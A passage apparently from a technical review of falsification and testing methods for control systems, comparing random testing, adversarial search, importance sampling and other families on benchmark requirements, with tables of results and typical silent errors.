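| Gearbox stays in third gear for 2.5 seconds | 1.5 | 13 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Three speed limits at low engine speed | 149 | 43 | 163 | 351 | 239 |
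| Neural network positions a magnet accurately | 277 | – | 127 | 158 | 76 |

Random sampling almost never holds the throttle down long enough to violate the first requirement. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-5 (since superseded), violated it on the first run of every trial. It was given the requirement and the names of the inputs, and full throttle with no braking is an obvious guess. The benchmark is also public, so it may have been in the model's training data. In the second row, violations are so common that no search method can save many runs compared with random testing.

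The third requirement shows how a score can slow a search down. It limits the car's speed only if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute. Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 and the car is 5 units below the first speed limit. The robustness value is the larger of 400 and 5, so the search tries to lower the engine speed and ignores the car's speed. Easing off the throttle lowers both, which takes the car further from breaking the limit. ForeSee is designed to handle such differences in scale but still did no better than random sampling.

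On the magnet problem, the only one in the table with a learned controller, every guided tool that reported results needed fewer runs than random sampling. But random sampling still found a violation within a few hundred runs. The controllers in the study by Lin and colleagues failed more rarely, but still at least once in 1,800 runs. None of these comparisons covers a controller that fails once in 100,000 runs, where random testing needs very many runs and Uesato and colleagues reported their largest advantage over it.

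### What each family needs and returns

Corso and colleagues recommend optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning for finding failures or the most likely failure, and importance sampling for estimating the failure rate. The next table adds the other families of methods and the error each can make without visible signs.

| Family | What it needs | What it returns | Typical silent error |
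|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Probability model, many runs | Failure rate with valid error bars, failures in natural proportions | No failures seen, though the rate is still too high |
| Prior random testing | A range for each setting, a guess about which tasks are hard | An early failure | Failures far from the guess take much longer to find |
| Adversarial search | Informative score; probability model to find likely failures | A few severe or likely failures | Repeats one failure, or earns reward without causing any |
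| Importance sampling | Probability model, exact importance weights, usually a score | Failure rate | Misses a failure region and reports a small error |
| Splitting | Score, probability model, several batches of runs | Failure rate and a set of failures | The score leads away from the most common failures |
| Failure predictor | Records from weaker controllers, or many labelled runs | Ranked scenarios, a proposal distribution | New kinds of failure get low scores |
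| Quality-diversity search | Score, hand-picked behaviours, many runs | A map of different failures | Many cells with the same cause |

Researchers have tested these families of methods on different controllers, with different simulators and definitions of failure, so the published speed-ups cannot be used to rank them. Mazouni and Gotlieb call for a shared framework with standard tasks and measures. *Drivora* (2026) provides part of such a framework for driving. It gives 12 driving systems a common interface and can run simulations in parallel, but it leaves a broad comparison of testing methods to future work.
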